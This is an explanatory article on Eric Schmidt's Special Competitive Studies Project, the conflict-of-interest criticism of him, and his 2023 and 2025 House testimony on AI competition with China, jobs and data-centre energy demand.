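# Eric Schmidt and the Special Competitive Studies Project in congressional testimony on AI

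## The Special Competitive Studies Project, its chair and the criticism of his influence

Eric Schmidt is an American computer scientist and investor who was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011 and also served as its executive chairman and technical adviser. In October 2021 he founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a policy organisation on AI and national competitiveness, and he was its chair when he testified to House committees in March 2023 and April 2025.

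Two terms recur in his testimony and the debate around it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with human-level ability across cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI more capable than humans. Schmidt described it to Congress in 2025 as the stage after human-level AI.

SCSP is largely Schmidt's creation. His family's foundation is its parent, and its chief executive and much of its early staff came from a federal commission he had chaired. Readers can better judge his testimony if they know what SCSP wants from Congress and what he stands to gain if Congress agrees.

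### From federal commission to private foundation

Congress created that commission, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy. It was to recommend how the United States should develop AI for national security and defence. Schmidt chaired it from 2018 to 2021. Until 2020 he also led the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, according to *Dr. Eric Schmidt*, his witness biography for the House. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, co-chaired NSCAI, and Ylli Bajraktari, a former chief of staff to the national security adviser H.R. McMaster, ran its staff.

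NSCAI delivered a 756-page report in 2021. Miller (2021) reported in *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges to Continue* that the team behind the report would carry on after the commission closed, and that Schmidt was committing his own money to the effort. According to Wikipedia's article *Special Competitive Studies Project*, the commission ended on 1 October 2021 and Schmidt announced SCSP four days later.

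SCSP's announcement, *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021), introduced a bipartisan board. Schmidt and Work served on it with Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense for policy; Nadia Schadlow, a former deputy national security adviser; and Mac Thornberry, a former chair of the House Armed Services Committee. Bajraktari became chief executive. Schmidt said, "Our government cannot be a passive actor, but it needs help."

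SCSP was modeled on the Special Studies Project, which Nelson Rockefeller launched in 1956 and Henry Kissinger led. That project gathered prominent thinkers to work out a national strategy for the Cold War. In *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*, a paper for the Senate, Bajraktari recalled that he and Schmidt set up SCSP at Kissinger's urging. On its website, SCSP credits the older project with shaping the Eisenhower administration's policies and both parties' 1960 presidential campaigns, and sees "the same potential" in itself. SCSP was therefore founded to have influence, and the arguments are about how much it has and whose interests it serves.

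SCSP differs from the commission most in its legal form. In the 2021 announcement, SCSP described itself as a private foundation and a subsidiary of another private foundation, the Schmidt Innovation Fund (in full, the Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation). NSCAI had to comply with the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governs outside panels that advise the government. According to SCSP's *Who We Are*, its current chief of staff, Angela Arriola Ponmakha, was the NSCAI official responsible for that compliance. Outsiders could also request the commission's papers under the Freedom of Information Act. Neither law applies to a private foundation, which must make its annual tax return public but has to disclose little else.

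Tax law also constrains SCSP. It penalises private foundations for lobbying on particular bills but exempts nonpartisan research, and also advice that a legislative committee requests in writing. This is probably one reason so much of SCSP's output consists of reports, conferences and invited testimony.

### Money, staff and the question of who is chair

The public financial figures are for SCSP's parent fund. ProPublica's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation* lists revenue of $407 million for 2024, expenses of $313 million and total assets of $1.59 billion. These figures cover all of the fund's activities, so they don't show SCSP's own budget.

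SCSP has backers besides Schmidt. It runs a yearly fair and conference in Washington, the AI+ Expo, where technology companies meet officials and military officers. SCSP's *Press Releases* for the 2025 event list OpenAI, Palantir, Microsoft, Google and the chip designer Arm among its partners, along with several news organisations that cover this field, including Politico and Punchbowl News. A "partner" may not be a sponsor, but SCSP (2026) called Google a returning sponsor of the 2026 expo. SCSP also runs a task force with NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, on AI and the future of work.

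*Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's AI Expo serves up visions of war* (Goldman, 2025) described drones buzzing over a crowd of technology executives and uniformed Army officers, and identified Schmidt as the project's chair and a major funder. AI companies were already welcome in Washington by then. A companion piece (Fortune, 2025) described agencies as eager to deploy the companies' models and credited Schmidt with a large part in bringing Silicon Valley and Washington together that week.

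SCSP's staff list is a better guide to its size than its parent organization's accounts. The most recent version lists 44 people below the top leadership, 12 of whom worked at NSCAI. Those 12 include the chief operating officer, Michael Gable, who was the commission's chief of staff and before that directed operations at the Defense Innovation Board. The legal director was the commission's general counsel, and the vice president for communications did similar work there. SCSP also lists more than 80 current and former expert advisers, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and venture capitalists Ben Horowitz and Reid Hoffman.

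Schmidt most likely still chairs SCSP, although one Chinese report called him its former chair in June 2026, probably by mistake. The report, *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026), from the technology site IT之家, covered his criticism of Chinese open-source AI in a talk at the expo that May. SCSP (2026) called him "SCSP Chair" in its caption to the video of that talk, and its team page listed him as chair the same month. Aspen Security Forum's speaker profile, *Eric Schmidt*, still gave him the title in July. The Chinese article also calls the event the second expo, when it was the third. The newest version of SCSP's team page lists no names under "Leadership", but Bajraktari's name is missing too, so the omission is not specific to Schmidt.

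### What SCSP asks of government

SCSP argues that the United States is in a technological and economic contest with China, and that the years to 2030 will decide it. The title of its first big report, *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (September 2022), reflects that timetable. SCSP has a wider remit than NSCAI had, covering technologies other than AI and concerns other than national security, with panels on foreign policy, intelligence, defence, the economy, society and future technology platforms. A government can adopt or reject SCSP's specific requests but not "winning by 2030", so the requests are more useful for judging its influence.

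Bajraktari set out many of them in his Senate statement, written in autumn 2023 for the AI Insight Forums, a series of meetings convened by Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues. He wrote that America led in AI but could not take its lead for granted while China built AI into its national strategy. His remedies covered funding, tools, people, organisation and governance, and some have fared much better than others.

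He asked Congress for $32 billion for AI research and development outside defence, a figure that came from NSCAI. Schumer and his three colleagues endorsed it in their May 2024 policy roadmap, which did not itself provide any money. He also asked for a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of data and computing power for researchers and students who cannot afford their own. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot version in January 2024. He also wanted a higher cap on H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreigners, but the administration was hostile, and in September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions.

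The Technology Competitiveness Council is the proposal closest to Schmidt's own theme of how government should organise itself. This White House body, chaired by the Vice President, would write a national technology strategy and coordinate the scientific, economic and security sides of policy on AI and other emerging technologies. A separate Office of Global Competition Analysis would study long-term trends abroad and tell the council which technologies mattered most. NSCAI had recommended such a council in 2021. Bajraktari was still asking for one in 2023, so the White House had not set it up by then. The recent items in SCSP's *Press Releases* are about new commissions, the expo and the NVIDIA task force, and none announces a White House council.

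SCSP has made a similar argument about how the armed forces are organised. It proposed that the Pentagon create a Digital Command and a Digital Warfare Corps because the existing structure could not take full advantage of new technology, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Special Competitive Studies Project*.

SCSP's energy work centres on fusion, the release of energy by joining light atomic nuclei, which companies hope to use to generate electricity. It employs fusion specialists, including Caleb Barnes, whose report on the American fusion supply chain it published in December 2025. Schmidt's requests to the House in April 2025 covered energy more broadly.

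SCSP's most ambitious recent project is the National Security Commission on Robotics for Advanced Manufacturing, announced in March 2026 (SCSP, 2026). Bajraktari co-chairs it with two sitting senators, the Republican Ted Budd and the Democrat Elissa Slotkin. The worry behind it is that America could lead in AI software and still be unable to build and deploy robots at scale. The commission aims to expand the use of robots, increase domestic production and train a workforce for both. It released ten preliminary findings in October 2026, too recently to judge whether government will act on them. SCSP also announced a commission on quantum technology in March 2026.

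The robotics commission is a private initiative, although its name closely resembles NSCAI's and a reader could easily assume that Congress created it too. Still, the senators' participation shows that SCSP has access to lawmakers in both parties, which most think tanks cannot arrange.

Access does not prove influence. Bajraktari thanked Congress for turning many of NSCAI's recommendations into law, and Schmidt told the House in 2023 that about half had been adopted, but both men led the commission and were judging their own work. Even if every adopted measure matched a recommendation in the report, that would not show that the report caused it, because agencies, companies and members of Congress often wanted the same things, and some had wanted them earlier. In July 2025, for example, SCSP put out a release welcoming a White House document on AI. The release shows that SCSP liked the document,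 but showing that SCSP changed it would require drafts, correspondence or the word of the officials who wrote it.

### Investments, meetings and motives

The most serious criticism of Schmidt is that he invested in AI while advising the government on it as chair of NSCAI. CNBC published the main investigation in October 2022. According to Slashdot's quotation from it, Schmidt and entities tied to him invested in AI companies more than 50 times during his years as chair. CNBC's reporters concluded that he was "potentially positioning himself to profit" from the most promising young companies. The number of investments is a factual finding, but the statement about profit is an inference that he had an opportunity to benefit. CNBC did not show that any recommendation had made him money.

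Schmidt's spokesperson replied that he had followed all the commission's rules and procedures. People close to him told CNBC that he had disclosed the investments in a government filing that the public could not see. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a watchdog, Schmidt's disclosure of financial conflicts ran to 38 pages, far longer than those of the other commissioners, and the government withheld all of it when it answered a freedom-of-information request. If this is the filing that Schmidt's associates meant, he did disclose his investments, but taxpayers could not check what he had disclosed even though he was asking Congress to spend their money.

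There is little dispute that Schmidt acted legally. A syndicated story in the Sherbrooke Record, apparently from 2023, found no indication that he had broken the law or any ethics rule as chair, and reported that he had met his filing requirements. Walter Shaub, a former director of the US Office of Government Ethics who was then at the Project on Government Oversight, called the investments "absolutely a conflict of interest" but "technically legal". Newsio quotes him as saying that a person who steers government policy on AI should not be "dipping your hand in the pot". He also thought Schmidt could have reduced the conflict in several ways. The spokesperson's answer about compliance does not really address Shaub's complaint that compliance was too low a standard.

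The CNBC text also partly defends Schmidt. The version that Common Dreams (2024) carried says that his conflict "is not unusual" and that Washington gives outside advisory committees a great deal of say over industries without requiring enough public disclosure from their members. This seems right, and it moves some of the blame from Schmidt to Congress, which wrote the rules, though it doesn't make his conflict any smaller.

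EPIC also charges that SCSP is a "privatized version" of the commission. The description is hard to dispute, since the chair, the co-chair and the executive director all moved from NSCAI to SCSP, a quarter of SCSP's present staff once worked for NSCAI, and SCSP itself advertises the continuity. The word "privatized" also implies that a public function and its influence have passed into private hands. But SCSP has no official powers, anyone may found a think tank, and Congress is free to ignore it.

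EPIC adds that an SCSP blog post attributed protective AI regulation to "FOMO" (fear of missing out) and "virtue signaling". Bajraktari's Senate statement is much milder. He wanted existing regulators to manage AI sector by sector, focusing on its most consequential uses, and accepted that a central authority might fill the gaps in the longer term. SCSP favours light regulation, but on this evidence it does not oppose all regulation.

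The Tech Transparency Project, another watchdog, reports that NSCAI staff were asked to help identify people for Schmidt to meet privately in China. As chair he was a "special government employee", a status for part-time advisers, and the rules bar such employees from using staff time for personal purposes. The group says the request raises "potential ethical concerns", a weaker claim than saying he broke the rule. It also suggests that he warned American officials about China's AI industry while seeking personal and business connections with it. He could also have wanted the meetings to gain first-hand knowledge of a rival he took seriously. Schmidt's spokesperson had said in 2022 that he followed all the rules as commission chair. That statement answered questions about his investments, but it would also cover these meetings.

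Critics further to the right have questioned Schmidt's motives. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, objected to a "revolving door" between government and special interests, and one of its officials told TheBlaze that Schmidt was lobbying for an aggressive AI policy "under the guise of competing with China", to the benefit of his own investments. The critics have produced no document showing that he acted from self-interest. The facts they rely on are equally consistent with sincere conviction, because someone who believes that AI will decide the contest with China has reason both to invest in it and to urge the government to fund it. When he launched SCSP, Schmidt offered his own explanation, which outsiders cannot test either: he wanted to give something back because federal grants had helped pay for his graduate work in the 1970s and 1980s.

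Schmidt's holdings overlap with his organisation's causes, and the overlap has grown beyond AI software. EPIC describes him as a founding investor in SandboxAQ, a company spun out of Google's parent that works on AI and quantum technology, and SCSP now has a commission on quantum. By May 2026 he was chair and chief executive of Relativity Space, a rocket company, according to GCEPS (2026), a Princeton economics centre that hosted him. SCSP published a report on China's commercial space industry in 2025. Schmidt also mentioned his investment in fusion to the House committee in April 2025, at the hearing where he asked its members to expand the country's energy supply.

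## The March 2023 testimony to House Oversight

Schmidt testified as SCSP's chair on 8 March 2023, a little over three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He appeared before the House Oversight Committee's subcommittee on cybersecurity, information technology and government innovation. Its chair, the South Carolina Republican Nancy Mace, called the session the first House hearing on AI in that Congress, according to the transcript, *Advances in AI* (House Oversight Committee, 2023). The other witnesses were Aleksander Mądry, a computer scientist at MIT; Scott Crowder, a vice president in IBM's quantum computing business; and Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group that presses for rules on AI. The committee listed Hickok as the minority witness, meaning the Democrats had invited her.

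Witnesses file written testimony in advance, so it is usually the most considered version of their views, though staff often help to write it. The oral statement lasts only five minutes, so what a witness includes indicates his priorities. Answers to members are unscripted and given from memory, which makes them good evidence of what a witness thinks but weaker evidence of the facts he cites.

Schmidt's written and spoken testimony differ a good deal. His written testimony never mentions China, but in his oral statement he called China "my primary focus". Someone who read only the written testimony would think his main concerns were democratic values, bias and the effect of AI on human thought.

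ChatGPT wrote about half of *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2023). Schmidt explained in the document that he had asked ChatGPT for a 1,000-word opening statement in his own voice. He printed the result in italics and judged it mostly accurate and "remarkably convincing". The draft is a bland plea for transparent, ethical, inclusive and secure AI. It leaves out national security, so ChatGPT seems to have imitated a technology executive in general better than it imitated Schmidt. The word "regulation" occurs only in ChatGPT's half, so anyone quoting the document should check whose words they are using. ChatGPT also wrote nearly all of Mace's opening statement, as she told the room at the end of it.

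### Three rules for platforms

In his half, Schmidt proposed three rules for online platforms: they must be able to establish where their content came from, know who is behind each account, and publish the algorithms that choose and promote content and be accountable for following them. These rules apply to companies that distribute content and would place no duty on a company for training a powerful model.

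Schmidt wrote that these were things "we all agree" needed doing. When he spoke, he dropped that phrase and offered "three principles", which was wiser, because people have never generally agreed on the identity rule. Anonymity protects dissidents and whistleblowers as well as foreign propagandists, and the US Supreme Court has long protected anonymous political speech under the First Amendment. His oral version was also milder, since a platform would need "some notion" of who its users were but could keep their names from other users. That would protect people from strangers, but not from a government or a hacker who obtained the platform's records.

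No other witness endorsed the identity rule, but openness about algorithms had more support. Mądry wanted the government to ask companies what their algorithms were meant to achieve, and Hickok wanted transparency for systems used in decisions about credit, jobs and policing.

Parts of the programme are now law, mostly outside Washington. A 2024 California act requires large developers of generative AI to mark what their systems produce, and in 2025 the state extended provenance duties to large platforms, starting in January 2027. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which predates the hearing, requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations. Twitter voluntarily published much of its recommendation code three weeks after Schmidt testified, but nobody could make the company follow the published code.

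China comes closest to having all three rules. It has required real-name registration since 2017, the filing of recommendation algorithms with the state since 2022, and labels on AI-generated content since 2025. This doesn't make the rules bad, but Schmidt's larger argument was that American technology would carry American values, and at least the identity rule fits Chinese values better.

### War, terrorism and China

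Mace asked how the country could make AI safe without stifling innovation. Schmidt began by dismissing the killer machines of the *Terminator* films, saying "we are precisely not working on those things". When Mace said "Not yet", he replied that developers were not doing it yet and were not likely to. Schmidt no longer ran an AI developer, so he was vouching for other people's intentions, and his assurance doesn't cover unintended harm.

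His answers to other members were much less reassuring. Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, asked how AI would affect relations with China, and Schmidt described a future war in which North Korea attacks the United States and China stops the fighting, all in one millisecond. He could not see how to build weapons and defences reliable enough to control a war too fast for human judgement. "I don't have a good solution for that," he said. The example is a thought experiment, and it fits an exchange of cyberattacks best, since no missile crosses an ocean in a millisecond. Mądry shared the worry, but was more troubled by the preparations for such a war than by the war itself, because people have no good intuition for making systems safe at that speed.

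Schmidt also told Kweisi Mfume, a Maryland Democrat, that AI was not ready to make "a final life critical decision" and might never be. He expected the armed forces to use it mainly for sensing and analysis, such as watching video feeds. Together, the two answers imply that the speed of war pushes commanders to hand over decisions that AI is not fit to make. Schmidt proposed no treaty, rule or technical limit to solve this problem.

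Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, hoped that the cost of the equipment would keep AI away from criminals. Schmidt told him it would not. In his opening statement, Schmidt had estimated that training a large model cost $100 million to $200 million, but he told Burlison that using a trained model to answer questions takes far less computing power, and that a terrorist who obtained one could run it on a laptop.

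Events supported Schmidt's account within days, at least for small models. Meta had released LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers in February 2023, and the trained parameters had leaked online shortly before the hearing. By the following weekend, hobbyists were running the smallest version on ordinary laptops. The largest models still need far more memory than a laptop has, so Schmidt's account was too simple for the most dangerous case. His basic point still holds for any open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

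Diffusion was also his reason for rejecting a secret Manhattan Project for AI, with all the work at one site in New Mexico. "The knowledge is moving too quickly," he told Burchett, and too many people around the world already had it. America would have to win by staying ahead and building strong defences. This argument complicated his own case, because if knowledge spreads that fast, a lead over China may not last long. He conceded to Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, that the research was public and could not be kept from China. He proposed restricting China's access to chips and training more software engineers in the West. He argued against a Manhattan Project again in a 2025 strategy paper.

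Members remembered Schmidt's description of Chinese competition at the hearing as "a national emergency". As evidence, he said that four or five American or British firms had extremely large language models, that China's Baidu had at least one, and that the largest such model outside any company belonged to Tsinghua University in Beijing. He also cited China's announced aim of dominating AI by 2030. These facts show that China was a capable rival with a plan, but not that there was an emergency. Schmidt himself said that America was ahead, though not by much.

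The members were persuaded anyway. Mfume said that the testimony had "scared the hell out of me" and that the talk of an emergency would keep his attention. Gerald Connolly of Virginia, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, agreed with Schmidt and called for an effort like the race to the moon. These remarks are direct evidence that Schmidt influenced what two members said that afternoon, and such evidence is rare in his case. They don't show that either member voted differently because of the testimony.

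### What Congress had adopted

Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat who had questioned Schmidt about NSCAI's report in 2021, asked him to grade the government's progress. Schmidt estimated that it had adopted about half of the commission's recommendations, through the annual defence act and by other routes. He added that the commission had been "kind enough to write the legislation for you as a hint".

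The estimate of how many recommendations Congress adopted was off the cuff, and such a count treats a minor reporting requirement as equal to a new institution. It also doesn't show whether Congress funded what it adopted. The remark about drafting is more useful because, if a commission supplies the wording of bills, anyone can compare its drafts with the statutes. A close match in wording would be much better evidence of influence than a match in aims.

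Schmidt called the lack of a civilian academy for digital skills the "largest omission". Students would study technology at public expense and work for the government in return, as cadets at the military academies do. He thought states or the big land-grant universities could run the programme with federal money. The proposal was new mainly in its scale, because the federal government already had a small programme, CyberCorps, that gives cybersecurity students scholarships in exchange for government service.

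Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, suggested a new military academy for technology. Schmidt did not want one. He said the existing academies already produced very good people, but the promotion system wasted them, for instance by putting a brilliant technologist on guard duty. He wanted the services to create a technical career path instead. He also complained that the Pentagon bought software on a 15-year cycle, when software needs continual revision. Mądry, who taught a course on AI to senior officers, agreed and said that organisational problems had "completely crippled" the department's adoption of AI.

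### Who should set the limits

Under Schmidt's approach to governing AI, American scientists, companies and government would invent the technology, and Congress could then "work on the edges where you have misuse". He dismissed Europe's approach, saying Europe would "lead in regulation and, therefore, not lead in anything else".

Hickok, by contrast, began with the question in the hearing's title and said the country was not ready, because it lacked the guardrails, laws, public education and government expertise it needed. Her *Testimony and Statement for the Record* (Hickok, 2023) listed hiring systems that disadvantage disabled people, health algorithms that make inaccurate predictions for Black patients, and false arrests after facial recognition. She warned that if Congress waited for harm to emerge, it might act too late. She asked for legislation on transparency and bias, and for the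 overdue rules on how federal agencies use AI. The White House budget office issued those rules a year later, and the Trump administration replaced them in 2025.

The disagreement is about where the harm comes from. Schmidt's formula covers misuse, such as a fraudster cloning a voice, but most of Hickok's examples involve AI used as intended, such as an employer buying a biased hiring tool and using it as the seller meant it to be used. Hickok also feared that one system's mistake would become another system's input, so that a person wrongly refused credit might then lose a flat or a job. Schmidt acknowledged bias and inequality in his written testimony and wrote that technologists should not make the decisions alone, but his spoken formula left most of the decisions to them.

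Mądry's position was between theirs. He expected a few companies to build the expensive models and thousands of others to build products on them. The faults of one model would then spread through the economy, and it would be hard to say who was liable. He therefore argued that the government could not "abdicate AI to the big tech". But he also warned against rushed regulation, and wanted officials to begin by questioning the companies about their aims. He joined OpenAI later in 2023.

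### The forecast on jobs

William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked which jobs AI would create and which it would threaten. Schmidt said he had listened to predictions of mass displacement for 20 years, yet America was short of workers, especially truck drivers, whom automation was supposed to have replaced. He thought the most likely problem of the next 20 years or so was too few people to fill the jobs. Some jobs would disappear and others would be created, he said, but "on average, jobs go up". He told Greene the same and added that incomes would rise.

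His evidence was thin. The failure of earlier predictions is a weak guide to a technology he had described, earlier in the hearing, as the start of a new age. He also said that people who use a computer at work earn more, but employers tend to give computers to workers who were already skilled and well paid.

His later statements are gloomier. In April 2025 he predicted that AI would replace programmers. In October 2026 he extended the prediction to managers and coordinators, in a podcast interview released by Norges Bank Investment Management (2026), which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Fore (2026), in *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks*, quoted him on the "glue people" who plan, coordinate and pass information around a business. A friend of his had just laid off 20% of his staff, including some of these workers. Schmidt guessed that a company of 10,000 had "a couple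 of thousand people who you don't need", and told employers to find a legal and humane way to move them out. Fore also reported that Schmidt owned about 1% of Anthropic, a stake worth about $20 billion if the company reached its target valuation of $2 trillion.

This doesn't strictly contradict the 2023 forecast, because companies can shed a fifth of their staff while total employment grows, and the forecast's 20 years run until 2043. But in 2026 he was telling employers which workers they could do without, though he had expected in 2023 that AI would make workers more valuable to them. He still saw openings for inventors, salespeople, leaders and people who can talk to the government, but did not say that there would be enough of them.

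He had also signed a public warning that July. *We Must Act Now*, a short statement organised by four economists, came out on 13 July 2026 with more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). The lab's announcement does not mention Schmidt, but Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) and The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see where AI is taking the economy* both name him as a signatory. The statement, which Axios printed in full, warns that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, bringing major gains in living standards but also risks that could include "large-scale job displacement". It does not forecast net job losses.

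Economists were also divided. A Wall Street Journal survey of 16 of them a month earlier found that eight expected no net change in jobs, five a net loss and three a net gain, according to a newsletter item reposted in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). In 2023 Schmidt had expected a net gain, the least common view in the survey.

The statement differs from Schmidt's 2023 position more on government than on jobs. Its signatories want policymakers to act now and build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI, which is much closer to what Hickok asked for than to minor adjustments. Three years earlier, Schmidt might well have agreed with the economist John Cochrane, who objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing" and said he was glad nobody had steered the steam engine.

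## The April 2025 testimony to House Energy and Commerce

The hearing of 9 April 2025 grew out of a talk Schmidt gave at the Library of Congress about *Genesis*, a 2024 book on AI that he wrote with Henry Kissinger and the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, heard the talk. In *Opening Statement*, Guthrie (2025) said he had left thinking that all of Congress should hear it, and that the book had given him "a sense of mission" and a direction for the committee. He therefore called a hearing of the full committee, which normally leaves such sessions to its subcommittees.

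Guthrie acted on what he had heard, which is better evidence of Schmidt's influence than members' praise for him in 2023. It shows influence over a committee's agenda, though not over a law.

The other witnesses were Manish Bhatia of the memory-chip maker Micron; David Turk, deputy energy secretary under President Biden; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, who had published a strategy paper with Schmidt a month earlier. Democrats spent much of their time on President Trump's new tariffs, which were in the news that week.

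### From computing power to the balance of power

Schmidt opened by calling the AI revolution "underhyped", according to the official transcript, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025). He said people thought of AI as ChatGPT, but the newest systems could reason and plan. He predicted that AI programmers would replace traditional ones, and that within a year the industry would build AI mathematicians as good as top graduate students. Such systems need far more computing power than a chatbot because they go back and forth through thousands of steps, as he later told the New York Democrat Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The extra computing takes more electricity, which America was not adding fast enough.

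He then explained why the shortage mattered for security. Some people expected human-level AI within three or four years, he said, and the industry thought superintelligence could arrive within a decade. He said China was "very close behind", and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised everyone by matching some of the top models. If China reached superintelligence first, he said, the global balance of power would change in ways nobody could predict. Schmidt said he worried about this much more than about Taiwan.

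The argument depends on a small lead being decisive. Randy Weber, a Texas Republican, asked what would happen if China had the better AI. Schmidt replied that a six-month lead sounds short, but that if progress is nearly vertical the follower can hardly ever catch up. In his written testimony, he described how progress might become that fast, with AI starting to train itself on data it had generated and needing only electricity to improve. He expected this to happen first in mathematics and programming, because a computer can check a proof or test a program without a physical experiment.

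That is a good reason to expect fast progress in those two fields, but not everywhere. Biology needs experiments, as Schmidt noted, and an army needs factories. For a lead to grow, the follower must also be unable to copy the leader. Schmidt had told Congress in 2023 that AI knowledge spread too quickly for a secret project to contain it, and at this hearing he said there was a lot of evidence that Chinese companies had copied from American models. If copying is that easy, a six-month lead may stay at six months. He did not reconcile these statements about copying with his argument about the lead. He also did not discuss how China might react if it saw America about to win, although his paper with Wang was largely about that.

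### Checking the energy figures

Schmidt said companies were planning data centres of 10 gigawatts each. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The estimate he thought most likely was that data centres would need an additional 29 gigawatts by 2027 and "67 more" by 2030, but he did not name its source. Speaking with Ocasio-Cortez, he rounded the total to 90 gigawatts over three to five years and called a building programme of that size "insane".

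Multiplying gigawatts by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the energy used in gigawatt-hours, and dividing by 1,000 converts that to terawatt-hours. American power plants generated about 4,300 terawatt-hours in 2024.

| Additional demand | Energy over a full year | Share of 2024 US generation |
|---|---|---|
| 29 gigawatts, by 2027 | 254 terawatt-hours | 6% |
| 67 gigawatts, if that is the whole increase by 2030 | 587 terawatt-hours | 14% |
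| 96 gigawatts, if the 67 come on top of the 29 | 841 terawatt-hours | 20% |

The last row is the natural reading of "67 more", and it fits the figure of 90 gigawatts that Schmidt gave Ocasio-Cortez. It is an upper limit, since data centres do not draw full power all year. For comparison, US nuclear reactors produce a little under a fifth of the country's electricity.

Turk used more cautious numbers, saying in *One Page Summary of David M. Turk Testimony* that data centres consumed 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and could reach 12% by 2028. His full statement gave a range of 6.7% to 12% for 2028, citing Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Schmidt's 2027 figure is compatible with that range, since adding 29 gigawatts to what data centres already use would bring their share to just under 10%, assuming that generation grows to match.

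His 2030 figure brings the share to about 20%, which is high but not absurd. Jacobson (2026), in *Data centers need a lot of energy*, a PolitiFact fact-check, found that federal and independent studies projected shares of 9% to 25% for dates between 2028 and 2050. Schmidt's figure is near the top of that range, and for an early date. Turk also cited a forecast that total demand would grow by 128 gigawatts in five years, and Schmidt's 96 gigawatts would be three-quarters of that.

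Another of Schmidt's figures cannot be right. In the official transcript, he says that "many people" expect the industry's share of generation to go from 3% to 99%. Data centres would then use 99 times as much electricity as the rest of the country combined. If other demand stayed the same, they would use more than ten times what the whole world generates now.

The 99% figure is not in Schmidt's written testimony, and he did not say who believed it. Futurism's *Power Hungry* repeated the number. A social media user, festal, then called it a misquotation and posted a passage from Tech Policy Press's transcript that had 9%. But the version of that transcript in Iyer (2025), *Transcript*, also has 99%, and it carries a notice to check the audio before quoting. The post is therefore a reason to check the audio, but it does not establish that 99% is wrong. A 9% share would roughly fit Schmidt's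 gigawatt figure for 2027, but it is less than half the share implied by his figure for 2030.

### What he asked Congress for

Schmidt mainly asked for energy "in all forms", and soon. This put him at odds with members of both parties. When John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, said that renewables could not supply the constant power data centres need, Schmidt told him that was "not correct", because renewables with batteries now cost about the same as new natural gas. But he also wanted more gas and more pipelines, which many Democrats opposed. When Joyce reminded him that he had once favoured moving away from fossil fuels, Schmidt answered that the country no longer had a choice.

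Schmidt answered concerns about climate change by saying that AI would discover new materials and cleaner sources of energy, so building everything now would lead to a cleaner future. This is a gamble because it accepts certain emissions from new gas plants in return for discoveries that may not happen. He estimated that fusion, in which he had invested, would not be abundant until 2040 to 2045.

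Calling for "more of everything" also let Schmidt avoid some hard choices. He agreed with Julie Fedorchak, a North Dakota Republican, that the country should stop retiring power plants that were still somewhat economic. Later he told Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, that it probably made sense to replace coal plants with gas. He told Gary Palmer of Alabama that America needed full control of its supply chain, including energy, but advised Evans to buy the cheap solar panels that China was allegedly dumping. Each answer is defensible, but a government that wants both cheap power and independence from China has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

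Schmidt said new transmission lines took 18 years on average, and he wanted the federal government to override the state and local rules that delayed them. Bhatia cited a line of about 300 miles between Oregon and Idaho that had been in planning for almost 20 years and was still not under construction. Schmidt also wanted faster approval of small modular reactors, which factories could build in volume. America had none in use, and he said that even a "fast" approval took 12 years. He thought regulators had made a mistake decades ago by setting the radiation standard for nuclear plants below the natural background level.

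Schmidt openly disagreed with the administration on immigration. Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, pointed out that the 2017 Google paper behind today's language models had eight authors, seven of them immigrants. He asked whether America could beat China if Trump's approach to foreign students and universities continued. "No," Schmidt said. He wanted every gifted mathematician and scientist to be in the United States, and warned that the administration's cuts to research funding would do harm for 50 years.

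He also said that tariffs are tax increases that slow progress and raise inflation. He defended the CHIPS and Science Act, which Trump had threatened to repeal. The 2022 law subsidises American chip factories. Schmidt said the country had made a mistake by leaving the business 25 years earlier and now had to pay to get back in.

Near the end of the hearing, Guthrie told the committee he had invited Schmidt to say what members needed to hear, and Schmidt did contradict the party that invited him. He was less independent of the technology industry. Although he appeared as SCSP's chair, he asked "What does the industry need?" and spoke of "our industry" throughout. Nearly everything he requested would have helped companies that build or use AI.

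Within months, the government adopted the parts of this agenda that suited its own programme but acted against it on renewables and immigration. In May 2025 Trump ordered the nuclear regulator to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its radiation standards. A tax law in July raised the credit for chip factories from 25% to 35% but phased out the credits for wind and solar power early. In September the administration imposed a new fee on H-1B visas. The nuclear industry had wanted faster licensing for years, so the May order is weak evidence of Schmidt's influence.

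### "Light touch" and mandatory testing

In his opening statement, Schmidt asked for "light touch regulation around cyber and bio threats". Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, asked what that meant. Schmidt said the government should first understand, at the secret and top-secret level, what China was doing, perhaps through a classified version of the AI safety institutes that several countries had set up. He said it was also "probably a good thing" to have an agreement under which the government knew what American companies were doing. He added that the companies were working hard to keep their models safe, and that he belonged to a group that discussed the subject informally every week.

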